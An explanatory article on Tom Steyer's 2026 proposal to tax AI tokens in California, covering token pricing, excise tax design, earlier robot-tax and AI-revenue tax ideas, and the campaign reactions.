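# Tom Steyer's proposal for a tax on AI tokens

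## Tom Steyer, AI tokens and the kinds of tax involved

In March 2026, Tom Steyer, a billionaire investor running for governor of California as a Democrat, proposed a small tax on each token that AI systems process for businesses. A token is a small piece of text or other data, and AI companies already measure and bill much of their work in tokens. His campaign's *Tom's AI Plan* (2026) would put the money into a new state investment fund, the Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund. The fund would pay dividends to Californians, finance education, training and job opportunities, and invest in the state's economy. Voters would have had to approve it. Steyer was eliminated in the June primary, and the tax has not become law.

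### Steyer and his fund

Steyer, born in New York in 1957, made his fortune in San Francisco. In 1986 he founded Farallon Capital, a hedge fund (a private investment fund for institutions and wealthy clients), with $15 million. It managed $20 billion by the time he left in 2012 to work on climate change. He founded the advocacy group NextGen Climate the next year and later co-founded a climate investment firm. In 2020 he ran for the Democratic presidential nomination, spent $253 million and withdrew without winning any pledged delegates. His run for governor cost more than $215 million. By late April 2026 he was a leading contender. Fortune (2026) reported that his Democratic rivals accused him of trying to buy the election with nearly 30 times the advertising money of the next Democrat.

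Protesters interrupted a Steyer campaign town hall in San Diego on March 31 over Farallon's past stake in a private prison company. Steyer called the investment a mistake, according to Gizmodo's *This California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI Tokens*, which put his wealth at about $2.4 billion.

Before promising to put an AI tax on the ballot, Steyer had campaigned for two other tax measures that went directly to California's voters. In 2012 he gave $29.6 million to the campaign for Proposition 39, which closed a loophole that had let companies operating in several states pay less tax in California. In 2016 he co-chaired the campaign for Proposition 56, which added $2 to the tax on a pack of cigarettes, mostly to pay for health care. Both passed with more than 60% of the vote, and each brought in roughly $1 billion a year.

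The newer part of the proposal was a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund that a government owns. It buys assets such as shares, bonds and property, and the returns pay for public purposes. Norway and Alaska have well-known ones. Both hold revenue from natural resources the governments already owned or controlled, a point Thomson Reuters reported from a critic of a separate AI proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders. Steyer's fund would instead depend on revenue from the new tax.

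The fund would also take time to build. If a state puts $10 billion into such a fund and earns 4% a year above inflation, it can spend $400 million a year indefinitely. Spending the $10 billion on training programs in the first year would pay for much larger programs than $400 million would, but would leave no money in the fund for later years.

### What a token is and what it costs

Language models do not work on letters or words directly. A piece of software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number, and the model does its calculations on the numbers. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) has a short example, the sentence "tiktoken is great!" (Tiktoken is the name of the company's tokenizer). One setting of the software cuts it into six tokens:

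`t` · `ikt` · `oken` · ` is` · ` great` · `!`

The common words "is" and "great" are each a single token that includes the space before the word. The unusual word "tiktoken" is split into three tokens, and the exclamation mark is a separate token. The model receives the six tokens as the numbers 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212, 0. An older setting also produces six tokens but splits "tiktoken" at different places.

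By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token of ordinary English is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so 75 words make roughly 100 tokens. The count for the same text varies with the model and the language, which complicates taxing tokens. Images and files also use tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF form.

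Businesses that connect their own software to a model usually pay by the token, at one price for input (everything they send) and a higher price for output (everything the model generates). Companies quote these prices per million tokens because a single token costs so little. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the current price of that model, one of the strongest on the market, as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

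Take a firm that sends the model a 3,000-word contract and asks for a 750-word summary. By the rule of thumb the contract is about 4,000 tokens and the summary about 1,000. The bill is then:

- input: 4,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000 = 3.2 cents
- output: 1,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = 4.0 cents
- total: 7.2 cents

The summary is a quarter of the contract's length but costs more than the contract did. It may cost even more than that, because many models work through a problem in tokens that the customer never sees. OpenAI bills these "reasoning tokens" as output. If Fable 5.2 used 2,000 of them on the contract, and Anthropic charged for them in the same way, the bill would rise from 7.2 cents to 15.2 cents for the same visible answer.

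Heavier work costs more. In an example on Anthropic's price list, an hour-long programming session with a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens. The tokens cost 50 cents, and Anthropic charges another 8 cents for the hour of running time, regardless of token use.

Customers also don't always pay the list price. Anthropic halves it for work that can wait, and doubles it for faster answers from Fable 5.2. When a customer sends the same material again and the system can reuse its earlier processing, the price of Fable 5.2's input drops from $8 per million tokens to 20 cents. One input token can therefore cost 80 times as much as another sent to the same model.

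### What the tax would fall on

All of these charges are for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Training comes earlier and sets the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the pricing of AI models, treats training as a one-time cost of between $1 million and $400 million per model. Each answer afterwards adds costs for chip time, memory and electricity. A tax on tokens doesn't apply to training, so a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model and owe no token tax until somebody used it.

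The same paper notes that buyers cannot store or resell tokens, since inference uses them up immediately. That makes them unlike most things governments tax by the unit. Smokers can stock up on cigarettes before a tax rises, or buy them from someone who did, but a business cannot do this with tokens, although it can run a large job before the increase.

Some inference involves no sale. Most leading American companies keep their models' parameters, also called weights, on their own computers and sell access. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back afterward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls models released this way open-weight models. A firm with suitable hardware can run one itself. It pays for the machines and the power but receives no invoice for tokens, so a tax that works through invoices would miss this use.

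How much this matters depends on how good the open models are, and they are fairly close to the closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that a British government institute had found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The finding covers only those capabilities, so it is a rough guide to the office work that most businesses would want done.

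### Per-unit and percentage taxes

A tax on tokens would be an excise tax, meaning a tax on a particular good, service or activity, such as fuel or tobacco. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, also calls the levy in a later federal bill an excise tax. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists a token tax among the taxes on AI companies and their products, along with a tax on AI revenue. He also lists taxes on data centers, which their operators would pay, and "robot taxes" on employers who automate.

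Lawmakers can set an excise tax as a fixed amount on each unit, whatever its price (a per-unit tax), or as a share of the price (a percentage tax). California drivers pay a per-unit tax and a percentage tax on gasoline. Since July 1, 2026, each gallon has carried an excise tax of 63.4 cents, plus a sales tax of 2.25% and any local district taxes, according to the state tax department's *Tax Rates for Motor Vehicle and Diesel Fuels* (CDTFA, 2026).

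A change in the price of gas changes the sales tax per gallon but not the excise tax. In Los Angeles County, the average price of a gallon fell by $1.089 in 66 days, to $5.35 on December 6, according to MyNewsLA's *LA, Orange County Gas Prices Drop Slightly* (2026). The 2.25% sales tax fell from about 14 cents a gallon to about 12. The excise tax stayed at 63.4 cents, so its share of the pump price rose from just under 10% to just under 12%.

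The same thing happens with tokens, and the swings are much larger. The table below takes the contract from earlier and adds two other Anthropic models: Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 undercut by a fifth, and Haiku 5.5, a small model for simple, high-volume tasks. It compares a 10% tax with a fixed tax of $1 per million tokens, or one ten-thousandth of a cent per token. Both rates are made up, and the calculations assume that all three models use the same number of tokens.

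| Model | Bill before tax | 10% tax | Tax of $1 per million tokens | Fixed tax as a share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.0 cents | 0.9 cents | 0.5 cents | 5.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2 cents | 0.72 cents | 0.5 cents | 6.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.09 cents | 0.009 cents | 0.5 cents | 556% |

The fixed tax is lower than the percentage tax on the expensive models, but on the cheap one, Haiku, it is more than five times the bill. Haiku's customers would find that hard to ignore, and a rate low enough to spare them would raise almost nothing from Fable. A percentage tax avoids this problem because it takes the same share of every bill, but it requires a price. When a firm runs an open-weight model on its own machines, there is no price to tax, although someone could in principle still count the tokens.

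The two taxes also differ in revenue. A percentage tax brings in less when prices fall, unless customers use enough extra AI to make up for it. Revenue from a per-unit tax depends on the volume of use, not the price. With gasoline, the usual worry is that inflation erodes the value of a fixed tax, so California law raises the fuel excise each July in line with consumer prices (it was 61.2 cents a gallon until the last increase). If token prices keep falling, a fixed tax on tokens would have the opposite problem. A rate that seemed trivial when voters approved it could become heavy relative to the price within a few years, even if nobody changes it.

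People use the name "token tax" for both kinds. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines it as a percentage surcharge on inference at the point of sale. At 10%, a token that sold for $1 would yield 10 cents in tax. The proposed tax would also exempt AI that one business sells to another, which is close to the opposite of a tax on business use. Steyer's campaign described its version as "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data, which on a plain reading is a per-unit tax. But the written plan credits the idea to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and describes Amodei's version as giving ordinary people a percentage of AI revenue.

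## 2017 to 2025: from robot taxes to a tax on tokens

Amodei suggested his version in May 2025, after eight years of argument about taxing robots. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates brought that argument to a wide audience in February 2017, in an interview with the news site Quartz. He said that a person who does $50,000 worth of factory work pays income tax and Social Security tax on it, and that if a robot takes over the job, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level." Morris (2017), in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, called the argument "rather stunning."

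Gates wanted the tax to slow the spread of automation, at least temporarily, and to fund other kinds of work, according to Quartz's *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*. He suggested government programs that would employ people to care for the elderly and work with children in schools. Slowing automation and raising money conflict to some extent, because a company that the tax deters from using a robot pays no tax on it.

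The European Parliament had just rejected a similar proposal, on February 16, to tax robot owners and use the money to train workers who lost their jobs, according to a Quartz passage that PJ Media (2017) reprinted.

In 2018 the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider made a more careful case, summarized by Irwin and colleagues, based on tax neutrality, the principle that taxes should not influence a firm's choice between a person and a machine. Suppose a worker can do a job for $50,000 a year and a machine can do it for $55,000, before tax. If taxes add $12,000 to the cost of the worker and $2,000 to that of the machine, the firm will pick the machine, even though it costs more before tax. Abbott and Bogenschneider's remedies included a higher corporate tax rate, a special tax on automation, and an end to tax deductions for investment in automation. A government could also get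 closer to neutrality by cutting taxes on wages, but it would lose revenue.

William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, liked Gates's motive but called his proposal "a really bad idea" at a seminar transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). He said he did not know what counted as a robot, since a definition covering any labor-saving technology would include washing machines and Microsoft Windows. He also thought it made little sense to tax investments that most government policy subsidizes.

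With a tax on tokens, nobody has to decide whether a machine is a robot, because AI companies already count tokens to bill for them. Irwin and colleagues, who favor token taxes, rate them as much easier to audit than an automation levy. But a token count doesn't show whether anybody lost a job. A company would pay the same tax on a thousand tokens that replaced a clerk as on a thousand that helped the clerk work faster.

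### Does US tax law favor machines?

The neutrality argument assumes that taxes fall more heavily on workers than on machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) checked this for the United States in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* No single US tax applies to all labor or all capital, so they calculated effective rates, which combine the taxes that affect a decision to hire or invest.

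For a machine, the effective rate compares what a firm earns on the investment with what the investor keeps. If the firm has to earn 5% a year, after allowing for wear, to leave its investors with 4.5% after tax, the effective rate is 10%. The economists calculated this rate separately for equipment, software and buildings, for companies that pay corporate income tax and those whose owners pay the tax instead, and for investment with borrowed money and with shareholders' money. Then they averaged the results, giving more weight to the kinds of investment on which firms spent more. For the corporate tax, they used what companies actually paid, which was 17.5% of profits in 2018, when the official rate was 21%.

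The sooner a firm can deduct the cost of a machine from its taxable profits, the lower its effective tax, because a deduction this year is worth more than the same deduction in ten years. A 2002 law let firms deduct an extra 30% of the cost in the first year, and the 2017 tax reform raised that to 100%. Firms can also deduct interest. With both deductions, the effective tax rate on a machine bought with borrowed money can fall below zero, meaning the government subsidizes the purchase.

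The labor rate consists mostly of the 15.3% payroll tax and an average income tax of about 10%. The economists left out the top 5% of earners because automation mainly threatens middle-income jobs. They added about three points because workers value a dollar of benefits, such as health insurance, at only about 65 cents. A second version also counts the public benefits that people lose when they take a job, worth about 8% of average pay.

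| What firms pay for | Effective tax rate |
|---|---|
| Labor | 25.5% |
| Labor, counting lost public benefits | 33.5% |
| Equipment and software in 2000 | about 20% |
| Equipment and software in the 2010s, before the 2017 reform | about 10% |
| Equipment and software after the 2017 reform | about 5% |

If a worker costs a firm $50,000 a year, a 25.5% tax on her labor is $12,750. Suppose a machine that could replace her costs $200,000 and earns 5% a year, or $10,000. At an effective rate of 10%, the tax on those earnings is $1,000. This somewhat overstates the gap between the two taxes, since part of the machine's price went to the people who built it, and they paid tax on their wages.

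Acemoglu and colleagues then used a model of the economy to estimate the best tax rates, which were 18.22% for labor and 26.65% for capital. In practice, labor is taxed more than capital. Moving to the estimated rates would raise employment by about 4%, but the gain in welfare would be small, equal to 0.38% of consumption. If Congress left both rates alone, the best automation tax in the model would be 10.15%. Firms would then automate a further task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%.

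The argument for the automation tax is that when a machine does a job only slightly more cheaply than a person, replacing the person puts them out of work and gains society very little. A tax on only those cases would barely reduce productivity, and it would not touch the tasks that machines do far better. A tax on every token would be much cruder, because it would also raise the cost of the most productive uses of AI.

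The ideal rates are much less certain than the measured ones because they depend on how much less people save when taxes cut their returns. Many theoretical models assume an unlimited response, which would push the ideal tax on capital toward zero. Acemoglu and colleagues relied on newer studies of wealth taxes, which found a much weaker response.

Critics have also disputed the measured rates. The technology think tank ITIF (2020) rejected a related MIT report's comparison of taxes and its advice to tax machinery more. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, denies that the tax code favors automation. He notes that firms can deduct workers' pay in full, whereas they long had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. In his account, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 only gave short-lived equipment the same treatment as wages.

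Muresianu compares the deductions that a firm takes. Acemoglu and colleagues also count the taxes that the worker and the investor pay, which account for most of the gap. Payroll tax applies to wages and has no equivalent for machines, so equal deductions don't remove it. The broader measure seems right for a firm choosing between a worker and a machine, and on that measure US law favors the machine. Muresianu concedes that the tax code caps what firms can deduct for training, and he would raise the cap.

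### Taxing ownership

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed taxing ownership instead of machines. In the essay "Moore's Law for Everything," which Steyer's plan cites, Altman (2021) predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labor toward zero. Most wealth would then lie in companies and land. He suggested two yearly taxes on these, which would go into an "American Equity Fund":

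- 2.5% of the market value of every company above a certain size, which the company would pay in its own shares
- 2.5% of the value of all privately held land, which the owner would pay in dollars

Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment from the fund, partly in dollars and partly in shares. Altman estimated the payment at about $13,500 per adult after ten years. He assumed that US companies, worth $50 trillion, and land, worth $30 trillion, would double in value over the decade, but that the taxes would reduce their value by 15%. A 2.5% tax on the resulting $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, which is close to his figure.

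Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can hide profits, delay them or move them abroad. He also thought that people who owned part of the economy would want it to grow. If a company handed over a 2.5% stake each year, shareholders who bought nothing more would own only about 78% of it after ten years. Altman worried that companies would pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it. He proposed phasing the taxes in, with the full rates applying only once the economy had grown by 50%.

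Gale liked this plan much more than the robot tax. He loved the idea of making everybody an owner, and agreed with Altman that raising more from the income tax would mostly mean taxing labor more. But he worried that if the government taxed only companies and land, people would avoid the tax by moving money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that companies at least have a share price, which makes them easier to tax than people's total wealth. He also told the seminar that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad," and that his technological predictions were the ones to take seriously.

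Steyer's proposal, like Altman's, includes a public fund and payments to residents, but it would raise the money through a different tax. A sufficiently valuable supermarket chain that never used AI would owe Altman's tax but not a token tax.

### Amodei's 3% levy

Amodei's "token tax" came up in an interview in which he warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described the tax briefly: the government would take perhaps 3% of what an AI company earned each time a customer used one of its models, and the money would be "redistributed in some way." Amodei said the tax was obviously not in his economic interest, but he thought it would be "a reasonable solution to the problem."

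Despite its name, this tax is a percentage of a company's revenue from its models, so a government could collect it without knowing how many tokens the models had processed. On the 7.2-cent contract summary described earlier, a 3% tax would be about 0.22 cents. An AI company would owe the tax even while losing money, because it applies to revenue rather than profit. Use that brings in no revenue, such as a free chatbot, would not be taxed.

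Axios added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as fast as Amodei expects. To raise $1 trillion at 3%, AI companies would need about $33 trillion in revenue, more than the entire US economy produced in 2025. Spread over ten years, that is $3.3 trillion a year.

The interview left most of the design open, including which government would collect the money and whether business customers would be exempt. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei suggested more broadly that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income, Fortune (2026) reported.

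### What happens when wages shrink

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood proposed a theory of when a token tax would make sense. They presented it in slides at a September 2025 workshop and published the full paper in January 2026, both under the title *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They consider what governments should tax if machines become able to do practically all valuable work, and they divide the transition into two stages. In Stage 1, labor earns a shrinking share of income, but people still do most of the consuming. In Stage 2, autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it for their own purposes.

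The problem in Stage 1 is that modern governments rely heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a labor tax could ever raise, as a share of GDP:

**(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))**

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, so 1 − α is labor's share. If people keep 1% more of each dollar they earn, they work ε% more, so ε measures how strongly they respond to the tax. The top of the formula limits revenue to what labor earns, and the bottom reduces it because people work less at a higher rate, which leaves less to tax. Revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1 ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)), and multiplying that rate by labor's share gives the formula.

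Korinek and Lockwood put capital's share today at about a third. The table compares that with a possible future share of 80%. It uses an ε of 0.7, in line with the cross-country estimates that Acemoglu and colleagues cite.

| Capital's share (α) | Labor's share (1 − α) | Labor tax rate that raises the most | Most it can raise, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 68.2% | 45.5% |
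| 80% | 20% | 87.7% | 17.5% |

US taxes of all kinds currently raise about 25% of GDP. With capital's share at 80%, even a tax of nearly 88% on wages would fall well short of that. On these assumptions, a labor tax alone could no longer match today's revenue once capital's share passed about 70%.

The formula gives a ceiling, and nobody is recommending a rate of 68% or 88%. It also uses shares of GDP rather than dollar amounts, and the economy might be much larger by then. If GDP tripled while capital's share rose to 80%, the maximum labor tax revenue would be higher in dollars than now. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge this, but expect governments would still look for other revenue because inequality would be worse.

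Labor's share of income has not yet changed on anything like the scale of Stage 1. Acemoglu and colleagues report that it fell from 63% to 56% in private businesses outside farming between 1980 and 2017. Muresianu uses a measure that leaves out depreciation and production taxes, and finds that it has stayed around 70% since 1940. Korinek and Lockwood say that large-scale displacement isn't certain, and Muresianu expects AI to raise tax revenue if it makes the economy grow faster.

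If Stage 1 arrives, they would shift taxation toward consumption. A 25% consumption tax adds $25 to a $100 purchase, so it takes a fifth of the $125 the buyer spends. In their model, this tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on the wealth people already have, so it still raises money from the owners of capital when wages have dwindled. Because the rate is the same every year, the tax gives people no reason to spend sooner or save less.

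Korinek and Lockwood treat a token tax as one of these consumption taxes if it applies only to final use, such as a household's chatbot subscription. They would exempt business use, which Steyer wanted to tax, and collect the tax through a value-added tax (VAT), a general tax on consumption that most rich countries have and the United States doesn't. In practice, that comes close to charging ordinary sales tax on AI services. Taxing tokens at a higher rate than other purchases would need a separate argument, because economists usually advise taxing most goods at the same rate. Korinek and Lockwood think the case for this advice could weaken in Stage 1, for instance if some goods are much easier than others to buy without paying the tax.

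By Stage 2, a tax on what people consume would miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which an AI system owns all the capital and people live entirely on what the government takes from it. If the government takes too much, the capital grows slowly and there is less for people later. In the simplest version, the best annual tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. With less flexible preferences and very productive capital, their example gives about 11%. Korinek and Lockwood consider taxes on computing hardware harmful in Stage 1 because these taxes discourage investment, but in Stage 2 they would become a main source of revenue.

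Anthropic discussed token taxes in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), published that October, before the full paper came out. It covered nine kinds of policy, grouped by how disruptive AI turns out to be. Taxes on tokens or computing power were in the middle group, for a world in which AI measurably lowers wages and puts many people out of work. Anthropic wrote that such taxes "deserve serious study" even though they would directly reduce its revenue and profits, but that the ideas it discussed were not necessarily its own positions. It also identified Korinek as a member of its Economic Advisory Council.

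Anthropic's reasons for the tax also differed in part from Korinek and Lockwood's. Anthropic suggested that taxes on automation could offset the harm that rapid automation does to displaced workers, which is close to what Gates had argued in 2017. Korinek and Lockwood looked only at how to raise revenue, and set aside the use of taxes to steer technology. Anthropic listed a sovereign wealth fund among the responses to the most disruptive scenarios, whereas Korinek and Lockwood would set one up before Stage 1 begins, as insurance, since nobody knows how AI will turn out.

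Muresianu objected to all of these taxes, comparing them to taxing railroads in the late 19th century to slow them down. The comparison is a good objection to Gates's robot tax, which was meant to slow automation. It is a weaker objection to a tax that does not fall on businesses, and Muresianu recommends that the United States adopt a VAT.

Anthropic mentioned some uses for the money that would cost far less than a basic income. One was a program for workers who lose their jobs to automation, which the researchers Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning modeled on existing aid for workers displaced by foreign trade. Its cost would start at about $700 million a year. A levy at Amodei's 3% would cover that once AI companies took in about $23 billion a year from their models.

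## March and April 2026: what Steyer proposed

Tom Steyer made the token tax a campaign promise on March 4, 2026, when he released his AI plan. He was the first of the leading candidates for governor to offer details on AI, according to DiFeliciantonio and Katzenberger's *Tom Steyer's tech and AI plan* (2026). The tax drew wider notice after a town hall in San Diego on March 31. Over the spring, Steyer and his campaign described it in several ways, and the differences affect who would owe the tax.

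### The March plan

Most of the plan covers other promises, including independent safety tests before AI products go on the market, human oversight of AI in hospitals, and a ban on social media for children under 16. The tax appears in one paragraph near the end, where Steyer says he would ask voters to create the state investment fund, which would be "paid for by a token tax on business AI use."

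In his campaign plan, Tom Steyer justifies the fund by arguing that if the AI industry makes as much money as it predicts, the public should share in it. A token tax fits that reasoning fairly well, since it raises a lot of money only if businesses use a lot of AI. The fit isn't perfect, because an AI company can process enormous numbers of tokens and still lose money.

The plan doesn't specify how the fund would divide its money among dividends, training and other uses. One of those uses, "strategic investments," could mean buying assets that earn a return for the fund, or public spending on the state's economy that might earn it nothing.

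Steyer added other uses for the fund as he campaigned. When somebody in the San Diego crowd called for AI companies to pay for utilities, he replied that the fund would "pay for a lot of it," Gizmodo reported. Under the written plan, data centers would instead pay for their own energy and for grid upgrades. In CalMatters' *Transcripts*, a set of interviews with eight candidates before the June primary, Steyer cited New Mexico, where he said a sovereign wealth fund "pays for everybody's childcare." New Mexico built its funds over decades, largely from oil and gas money.

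The plan also promises dividends to Californians while saying that they "want jobs, not universal basic income." The two statements are compatible if the dividends are small. A basic income is supposed to be enough to live on, whether or not a person works, whereas a dividend depends on what the fund earns. The $10 billion fund described earlier could spend $400 million a year. If it spent all of that on dividends, each of the nearly 40 million Californians would get about $10 a year, which would have to be several hundred times larger to approach a basic income.

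For most people, the plan relies on work. Steyer promised "hundreds of thousands of new jobs that AI can't do," mainly in care, teaching, construction and firefighting. His list also includes truck and bus drivers, a strange choice in a state where driverless taxis already carry passengers. In the plan, Steyer doesn't say how much of the cost of these jobs the fund would cover.

### The town hall and Steyer's reasons

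Gizmodo reported that about 100 people heard Steyer in San Diego, while his campaign's *Steyer Makes Lowering Costs for Californians Central Focus* gave a figure of more than 300. He compared AI with the loss of car and manufacturing jobs in the Midwest in the 1970s and 1980s. He said politicians at the time talked about retraining the workers but it mostly didn't happen, and he called this the biggest policy failure of his lifetime. He also compared AI with globalization in *It's Time for Big Tech to Stop Kissing Trump's Ring*, a post he wrote during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, saying that globalization displaced millions of workers "with no plan for what comes next."

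When a factory moved from Michigan to Mexico, Michigan could no longer tax it. But if AI replaces office workers in California, some of the companies that gain most will be based there, which helps Steyer's case.

Steyer also wanted to act before the jobs disappeared. In an interview for Nichols's *Tom Steyer Is Prepared to Take On the AI Billionaires* (2026), he compared AI to a tsunami and said that once it arrived, it would be "a little hard to get to high ground." This argument is stronger for the fund than for most of his other promises, because a fund that spends only its returns needs many years of deposits first, while a state can start a training program within a year or two of needing it.

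His second reason was that the public should own some of the gains. "We cannot have 12 trillionaires and 40 million people who can't make rent," he told the San Diego crowd, to applause. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that "the people need to own some of this upside," but the campaign's own account of the evening has "these companies need to own some of [the responsibility]." Gizmodo's version is more likely to be right, because he also said that evening that "we have to have an ownership in this," and he later told Nichols that the people of California "have to own part of this."

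A token tax would raise cash, so the public would own part of the AI industry only if the fund then bought shares in it. Altman's plan, described earlier, would have collected shares directly. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, similarly suggested that AI companies pay their tax to the federal government in stock.

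The third reason was that AI depends on "the experience, knowledge, and data from the people in this room." Companies train their models on huge amounts of text other people wrote, and few of those people received anything for it. But this only weakly supports a token tax in California. The writers live all over the world, and the companies used their work in training, which a token tax doesn't cover. Two companies that trained on the same public text would owe very different amounts if one had ten times as many business customers. The argument works better as a general claim that the public has contributed to AI and deserves a return.

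### First reactions

Steyer told the San Diego audience that he was the only candidate for governor with an AI policy. His rivals' answers to CalMatters give some support to this, since all of them discussed AI but only Steyer proposed a tax or a fund when asked about it:

- Xavier Becerra, a former state attorney general, said AI should "supplement, not supplant" workers.
- Katie Porter, a former member of Congress, came closest to Steyer's reasoning. She said the benefits should go to the workers whose skills and knowledge AI was using.
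- Antonio Villaraigosa, a former mayor of Los Angeles, wanted a plan to retrain people who lost their jobs.
- Tony Thurmond, another Democrat, warned against using AI to lay people off and save "a few bucks on staffing costs."
- Steve Hilton, a Republican and former Fox News host, thought it was too early to know what AI would do, and distrusted politicians who tried to manage it.
- Chad Bianco, the Republican sheriff of Riverside County, expected "massive improvements" but said the state would have to manage the downside.
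- Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, favored training and warned that too much regulation would push companies to other states.

Mahan soon went further. In a debate on May 5, he and Steyer both said they would tax AI companies and use the money to support workers, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Mahan said "the answer is to tax these companies" rather than to regulate them until they leave. He was an unlikely ally because he had promised not to raise taxes to fix the state's budget. In the same debate, he told Steyer that "raising taxes isn't always the answer," referring to property taxes on corporations.

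Mahan was also the tech industry's favorite candidate. Nguyễn (2026), in *Silicon Valley sees only one 'sane' Democrat running for governor*, reported that committees supporting him had raised more than $25 million, with donations from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, the venture capitalist Michael Moritz and Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman. By May this money was going to a candidate who also wanted to tax AI companies, so the donors may have cared less about the token tax than about regulation or the proposed tax on billionaires, which Mahan opposed and Steyer supported. Meta gave $950,000 to a committee backing Becerra, according to Nichols. Steyer responded that Mark Zuckerberg wanted "a friend in Sacramento" and that he would not be one.

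Steyer told the San Diego crowd that some of the people running the biggest AI companies considered his proposal fair, presumably meaning Amodei. Amodei had suggested a 3% levy on revenue the year before, which shows at most that he liked a related idea. In April, OpenAI published a policy paper that suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or new taxes related to automated labor, according to Bloomberg Government.

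Unions were friendlier to Steyer, though it is unclear how much the token tax contributed. The California Nurses Association, the California Teachers Association and the Service Employees International Union all backed him. Nichols, who writes admiringly about Steyer, thinks his message on AI helps explain their support. But Steyer also supported more money for schools and single-payer health care, which the nurses' union has wanted for years. The California Labor Federation endorsed Porter and Villaraigosa as well as Steyer. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, criticized Mahan most harshly, calling him "a puppet of these big tech billionaires."

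Tax specialists were more skeptical. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes, told Bloomberg Government that an excise tax on AI would hurt innovation and competitiveness. Lee Lockwood was open to a token tax, but under the theory he published with Korinek, business use would be exempt.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, doubted that anybody could define a token well enough to tax it. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," he said. He is too pessimistic about counting tokens, since AI companies already bill by the token. But he is right that the base was unclear, and clearer wording from Steyer would have helped.

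### What the wording leaves open

The March plan would tax "business AI use," which suggests that the businesses using AI would pay. DiFeliciantonio and Katzenberger read it that way and wrote that the tax would be "levied on businesses for AI use." The campaign reprinted their sentence without correction in *Steyer Unveils AI Plan to Lead the Future, Protect Working Families*.

The campaign website described a tax on "corporate AI use," but explained it as a charge of less than a cent on each unit of data "processed by Big Tech." Steyer's post used the same words. The wording suggests that AI companies would pay, and Gizmodo called the proposal a tax on AI companies.

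Steyer described the tax even less precisely in interviews. He told CalMatters that he had proposed "a very small fee on every calculation in artificial intelligence," and described it to Nichols in much the same way. A model performs billions of calculations to produce one token, so he probably meant "calculation" as a plain word for a token. But "every calculation" would also include non-business use, such as a teenager's homework questions.

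By mid-May, the campaign's *Tom Steyer Unveils "A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era" Plan* had replaced "Big Tech" with "large AI companies," and a spokesperson had told Bloomberg Government that the tax would cover "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers."

The table applies three of these phrases to four cases, taking each phrase on its own.

| Case | "Business AI use" | "Processed by Big Tech" | "Large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers" |
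|---|---|---|---|
| A large bank uses Google's model | Taxed | Taxed | Taxed |
| A bakery with five employees uses Google's model | Taxed | Taxed | Probably not taxed |
| A family uses Google's chatbot at home | Not taxed | Taxed | Not taxed |
| A large bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines | Taxed | Not taxed | Taxed |

The phrases give the same result only in the first case. The campaign may have meant to combine them and tax only what large AI companies process for large corporate customers. That version would be the easiest to defend to voters because it exempts the family and the bakery. But it would also exempt the bank in the last row, which could avoid the tax by switching to an open-weight model.

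"Big Tech" is also a vague term. It usually refers to companies such as Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and it isn't clear whether it includes Anthropic or OpenAI. Steyer may have counted Anthropic, since his post with "Big Tech" in the title opens by praising the company for standing up to the Trump administration. The post also promised support for "little tech," meaning startups and entrepreneurs, and low-cost computing power for small businesses. A tax on all business use would offset some of that help unless it included an exemption.

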